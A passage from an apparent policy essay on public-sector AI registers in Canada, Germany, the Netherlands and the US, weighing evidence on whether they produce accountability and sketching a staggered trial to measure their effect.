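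Having many users also protects a registry, especially if some of them are the companies that file. An electricity operator that could use the registry to check whether its neighbour relied on the same model would have a reason to defend it. But users who depend on a registry suffer when it is neglected. New Jersey's reporting rules for gas utilities refer to the federal methods without specifying a version, so a repeal of those methods could make the rules obsolete. California and New York specify the version they use by date. Colorado accepted late reports in 2026 because EPA's filing software was out of date for most companies. An AI registry that reuses other filings to reduce small firms' paperwork would need its own copy of the questions and a way to collect the answers if the original source disappeared.

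Opponents have less reason to attack a registry that costs companies little. EPA's $2.4 billion works out at about $290,000 for each reporting organisation, which is easy to campaign against even though the headline gave no period for the total. The European Commission's attempt to drop registration for exempted AI systems would have saved companies only about €100 each, and legislators rejected it.

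## Whether AI registers make anyone answerable

A registry can have a secure legal basis and thousands of entries without changing how anyone uses AI. Holding an organisation to account takes three steps. Someone has to learn something about what the organisation does, someone has to be able to demand reasons for it, and someone has to be able to impose a consequence if the reasons are poor, such as reversing a decision or shutting a system down.

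Suppose a city refuses a woman's benefit claim, and she learns from its register that software assesses such claims. She asks the city what the software concluded about her, and a court can overturn the refusal if the software was wrong. If the city left the software out of the register, she won't know to ask. If officials can ignore her question, or no court or ombudsman will take her case, knowing about the software doesn't help her.

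No one person has to take every step in holding officials to account. A journalist may find the register entry, a member of parliament may question the minister, and an auditor or judge may act on the answer. Peljto and colleagues cite Kemper and Kolkman's argument that transparency leads to accountability only if a critical audience can interpret the information and act on it. A register provides information, but it doesn't create that audience or give it the power to act.

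### What Canada's entries leave out

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems at 42 organisations. The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most have no entry.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read the whole register to see how it describes the people and offices around each system. Their framework divides public-sector AI into the algorithm (its data, purpose and uncertainty), the bureaucracy (its resources, training and legal limits) and the judgement that staff exercise. One researcher labelled recurring descriptions under these headings, and all four discussed doubtful cases. They also noted which topics were missing. They did not calculate how often independent readers would choose the same labels, and they did not test the systems or watch anyone use them.

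Many entries present AI as a way to save time, using phrases such as "reducing workload" and "managing backlogs". About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, but an internal tool can still affect people outside government. The border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost no information about how officers review a match, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is only a hint or automatically leads to a search.

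Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes. Some acknowledge uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or a test. Others stress accuracy and reliability even for error-prone tasks, such as checking identity documents, and a third group doesn't mention possible errors.

Many of these omissions probably result from the form, which has fields for a system's users, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, but apparently none for training, human review or error rates. A department could include these facts in its description, but it has little reason to. Canada could fix this fairly easily by adding questions to the form.

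New questions would not help with systems missing from the register. Chinook, the immigration department's tool for processing visa, study permit and work permit applications, has attracted wide concern but does not appear under that name. The researchers could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it under another name. Either way, an applicant who searches the register for Chinook will find no entry to ask about.

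### Two German platforms

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two platforms that come closest. They turned a 2025 proposal for a German register into checklists and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, missing or impossible for an outsider to check.

One platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), covers federal agencies. In May 2026 it described 115 active systems. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, had 1,305 entries, but its main purpose is to promote AI research and industry.

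The researchers group the problems of registers into scope, information and effectiveness, and they found all three kinds. On scope, participation seems to be voluntary, and they found no systems from the federal criminal police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. On information, agencies had left the marketplace's fields for data protection impact assessments empty for every system the researchers analysed. On effectiveness, neither platform lets readers comment on a particular entry, so someone who spots a problem has no obvious way to raise it there.

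The audit is a fairer test of Germany's arrangements than of registers in general. The marketplace exists mainly to help agencies find and reuse each other's software, so it predictably does little for the public. The researchers acknowledge that the checklists give a missing logo the same weight as a missing fundamental rights assessment, so the number of unmet items is a poor measure of how serious the gaps are.

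### Mapping a welfare tool from its register entry

Another way to test register entries is to give them to their intended users. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) did this with an entry from an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, a program that applies welfare eligibility rules and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision.

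Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops. The researchers drew a preliminary map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, mostly from the register entry. Participants then added what was missing and marked what they didn't understand.

The additions depended on people's jobs. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software. The civil society participants added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked when the city had carried out its risk assessments and whether they still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added least. They wanted to know how the software affected people, and one said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

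The researchers then used a method from safety engineering to work out how the safeguards could fail. In their example, a claimant's records are out of date, Avola gives the wrong advice, and a caseworker who trusts the software accepts it. The claimant complains, but the city handles complaints one at a time and doesn't notice that others have had the same problem. The claimant goes to the ombudsman, whose staff ask how the city tested the software. The city's assessment mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them. A court case would be difficult because nobody has evidence of how often Avola is wrong.

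This sequence is hypothetical, but its last gap has occurred in practice. In the register entry, the city stated only that it had done a fundamental rights assessment. The researchers read the assessment with the city's cooperation and found no evidence of rights violations. But the answer to the form's question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

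The study covered one tool and eight participants, so it can't show how registers work in general. In this case, the entry gave experts enough information to ask good questions, but accountability failed because even the internal document behind the entry did not contain the answer to one of the most important ones.

### Do registers make disputed systems look settled?

*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) argues that a register can do harm even if all its entries are accurate. The paper replies to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for presenting AI as an ordinary public utility. Floridi also thought cities would use AI better simply because someone might be watching.

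Cath and Jansen object that a city usually registers a system after deciding to use it. Public debate then starts with how the city should run the system, although residents may want to ask whether it should exist at all. They call this "ethics theater", comparing it to airport security measures that reassure passengers without making them safer.

They also argue that a short list can mislead people about a place they know well. Amsterdam's entry on automated parking control left out the scanning cars that private companies drove in the city. Another entry described cameras that monitored social distancing during the pandemic but left out the police's facial recognition trials in the same locations. Between January and August 2021, Amsterdam took two entries off the register's homepage, including the one on distancing, and the researchers could not find out why.

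Their evidence on what the registers left out is strong, but they did not measure whether reading a register makes people more accepting of AI. Their doubt that registers would ever include the most sensitive uses has proved only partly right, since the unnamed Dutch city lists its welfare tool as high-risk and the US inventory includes facial recognition for immigration enforcement. Journalists and campaigners have used the US entries to criticise the systems, so publication has hardly made them look uncontroversial.

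Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, takes a position between Floridi's and his critics'. She interviewed 27 people who run or use Dutch registers and analysed 33 policy documents. She agrees that organisations disclose selectively, but thinks the questions officials must ask themselves before filing could discipline an organisation. She concludes that registers are currently "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" rather than a meaningful form of transparency.

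If Nieuwenhuizen is right, some of the benefit of a register doesn't depend on the public. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because it comes from interviews, and officials who have spent months filling in a register have an obvious reason to believe the work was worthwhile. She calls the disciplining effect only a potential one.

### What defenders reply

Officials who run registers don't usually claim that an entry is enough. An Amsterdam official told NL Digital Government that registration is "a starting point" and that the real work is discussing safeguards, risks and responsibilities. The city first asks whether it should want to use the system at all, which is the question Cath and Jansen thought registers would push aside. But city staff hold that discussion, and residents may never hear about a system the staff reject.

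According to Eerste Kamer, the Dutch government also defended the content of its register's entries, telling the senate in June 2024 that the intended readers managed well with the existing descriptions. It accepted, though, that it may be hard for one register to serve both citizens and experts. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's auditors could not tell that year whom the city's register was meant to inform.

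Outsiders can use even a sparse register entry to request more information. The civil society participants in the Avola workshops thought freedom of information requests would be too difficult for most citizens, but expected journalists, academics and ombudsmen to make them. An entry helps because it names the software and confirms that an assessment exists. A request for that assessment is much harder to misunderstand than a request for everything a city knows about its algorithms.

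Reporters and critics in the United States already use AI inventories this way. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, used an inventory document to report on a planned system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, used the full federal list to argue that agencies were planning to hand sensitive functions to AI. The think tank New America, in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), urged the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to keep publishing, which suggests that outside groups value even an incomplete inventory.

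But no one is required to answer a newspaper's questions. When FedScoop asked Homeland Security to explain changes to its inventory in July 2026, the department did not respond before publication.

### What has followed from register entries

Register entries have led to consequences in only a few documented cases, and in most of those, officials changed the register rather than the AI. No lawsuit appears to have started from an entry. In the best-known Dutch case, campaigners persuaded a court that a welfare fraud detection system violated human rights, but that was before Amsterdam opened its register.

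The US Department of Transportation's inventory listed ChatGPT as helping to write code at the air traffic organisation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When FedScoop asked about the entry, the FAA replied that it was a mistake and that the agency did not use ChatGPT in any of its systems (*FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*). The department then removed the entry. The reporter would have had nothing to ask about without the entry, and the consequence of asking was a more accurate list.

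Homeland Security's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity. When GAO examined them for a report published in February 2024, officials said one was not AI. GAO compared the other, a tool that detects personal information, with 11 recommended practices. The department had fully followed four, but it had not documented where the tool's data came from or checked that the data was reliable. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO's page lists them all as open. Of these cases, this one came closest to changing how an agency runs its AI, because the auditors could demand documents and interviews, though they could only recommend changes.

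In the 2022–23 session, members of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, asked in writing about gaps in the national register. The state secretary replied, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, that the register contained 123 algorithms, that only some had every field filled in, and that this could be better. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member also asked how many government algorithms made decisions automatically, because the state secretary had been unable to say a few months earlier. Parliament later adopted a motion, and ministries agreed to put new high-risk systems straight into the register, according to a letter on berthub.eu. The government now reports on progress every year, though the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it was too early to make registration a legal duty. The questions led to more registration, but not to changes in any particular algorithm.

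**A facial recognition app that journalists found first.** ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and look for matches in government records. The events happened in this order:

- On 20 May 2025 the app became operational, according to a copy of ICE's entry on DHS AI Explorer.
- In June, 404 Media revealed that the app existed.
- Three Democratic members of the House then asked about its accuracy, databases and legal basis, as 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* reports.
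- On 3 November a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025) cited the press reports and repeated an earlier demand that ICE stop.
- On 28 January 2026 Homeland Security released an inventory that included the app. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) gives the date.

Lawmakers asked their questions without the inventory, which came out eight months after ICE began using its facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify. Some delay is unavoidable with an annual list. Still, the entries identified the Japanese company NEC as the supplier, which had been an open question until then, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. They also showed that the border agency runs the matching models and ICE only displays the results, so lawmakers should probably ask the border agency about the error rate.

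The department had been late before, in 2023, when it added facial comparison tools to its inventory. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the delay and gaps "concerning" (EPIC, *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory*, 2023). Court cases can also reveal what an agency uses. Representative Goldman's office (2026) published a letter to the department that cites ICE agents' sworn testimony about Elite, a Palantir tool, in an Oregon lawsuit.

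In July 2026 Homeland Security posted a revised AI inventory, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared with the January version. ICE had retired its Hurricane Score, used since 2019 to estimate whether people would abscond, and a résumé-screening tool that was only a few months old. The department had also deleted the entry for an assistant that sorted airport passengers' questions. It did not explain any of these changes. The retirements came after the April deadline for safeguards and after public criticism, but the tools may simply have worked badly.

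The same update disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that ICE and its parent department had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards.

A similar puzzle in the Netherlands shows why such cases are hard to count. The health inspectorate was preparing to register a model that scored risks in nursing care, but then stopped using it. According to the health ministry (Ministerie van VWS), the inspectorate therefore no longer had to publish an entry. Preparing to register the model may have exposed a weakness, as Nieuwenhuizen's account would predict, or the inspectorate may have already planned to replace it. If registers do lead organisations to drop bad systems before filing, those successes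 will not appear in the registers.

### Why nobody has measured the effect

No published study appears to estimate how much AI registers change conduct. The studies of toxic releases had many problems, but they at least had pounds of chemicals as a measure. An AI register lists systems, and a shorter list does not mean less harm, because an agency could retire five harmless chatbots while expanding one bad fraud model.

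Changes in the entries are also a poor measure of how agencies behave. An agency that starts to take its duties seriously will probably report more systems and admit more risks, so it will look worse than one that leaves the same questions blank. Researchers therefore need an outcome measured outside the register, but few governments recorded one before their registers opened. There is usually no good comparison group either, because a national duty tends to apply to every agency at once.

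A government that was about to introduce a register could avoid most of these problems by starting at different times in different places. Suppose it wants to cover AI in 90 local benefits offices. It could divide them into three groups by lottery and follow this timetable:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Files privately | Entries public | Entries public |
| Group B | No register | Files privately | Entries public |
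| Group C | No register | No register | Files privately |

In the second year, comparing groups B and C would show whether filling in the form improves decisions, which is Nieuwenhuizen's disciplining effect. Comparing A and B would show roughly what publication adds, though group A would also have had an extra year of practice.

To measure the outcome, experienced caseworkers could redo a random sample of each office's decisions without knowing which group the office was in. The sample should include decisions made without AI, because an office might respond to the register by dropping its software, which could leave claimants better or worse off. The caseworkers should also redo decisions from the year before the register starts, to check that the three groups began with similar error rates.

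Such a study would have to be large. If 8% of decisions are wrong, and registers reduce errors by about 8%, as publication reduced greenhouse gas emissions in the better studies, the error rate would fall only to about 7.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups, the study would need caseworkers to redo roughly 27,000 decisions in each. It would need more if mistakes tend to cluster in particular offices.

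Counting the decisions that tribunals overturn would take far less work, since tribunals already keep those records. But people can learn from a good register that software was involved in a decision and how to appeal. More of them would then appeal, so the number of overturned decisions could rise even if offices were making fewer mistakes.
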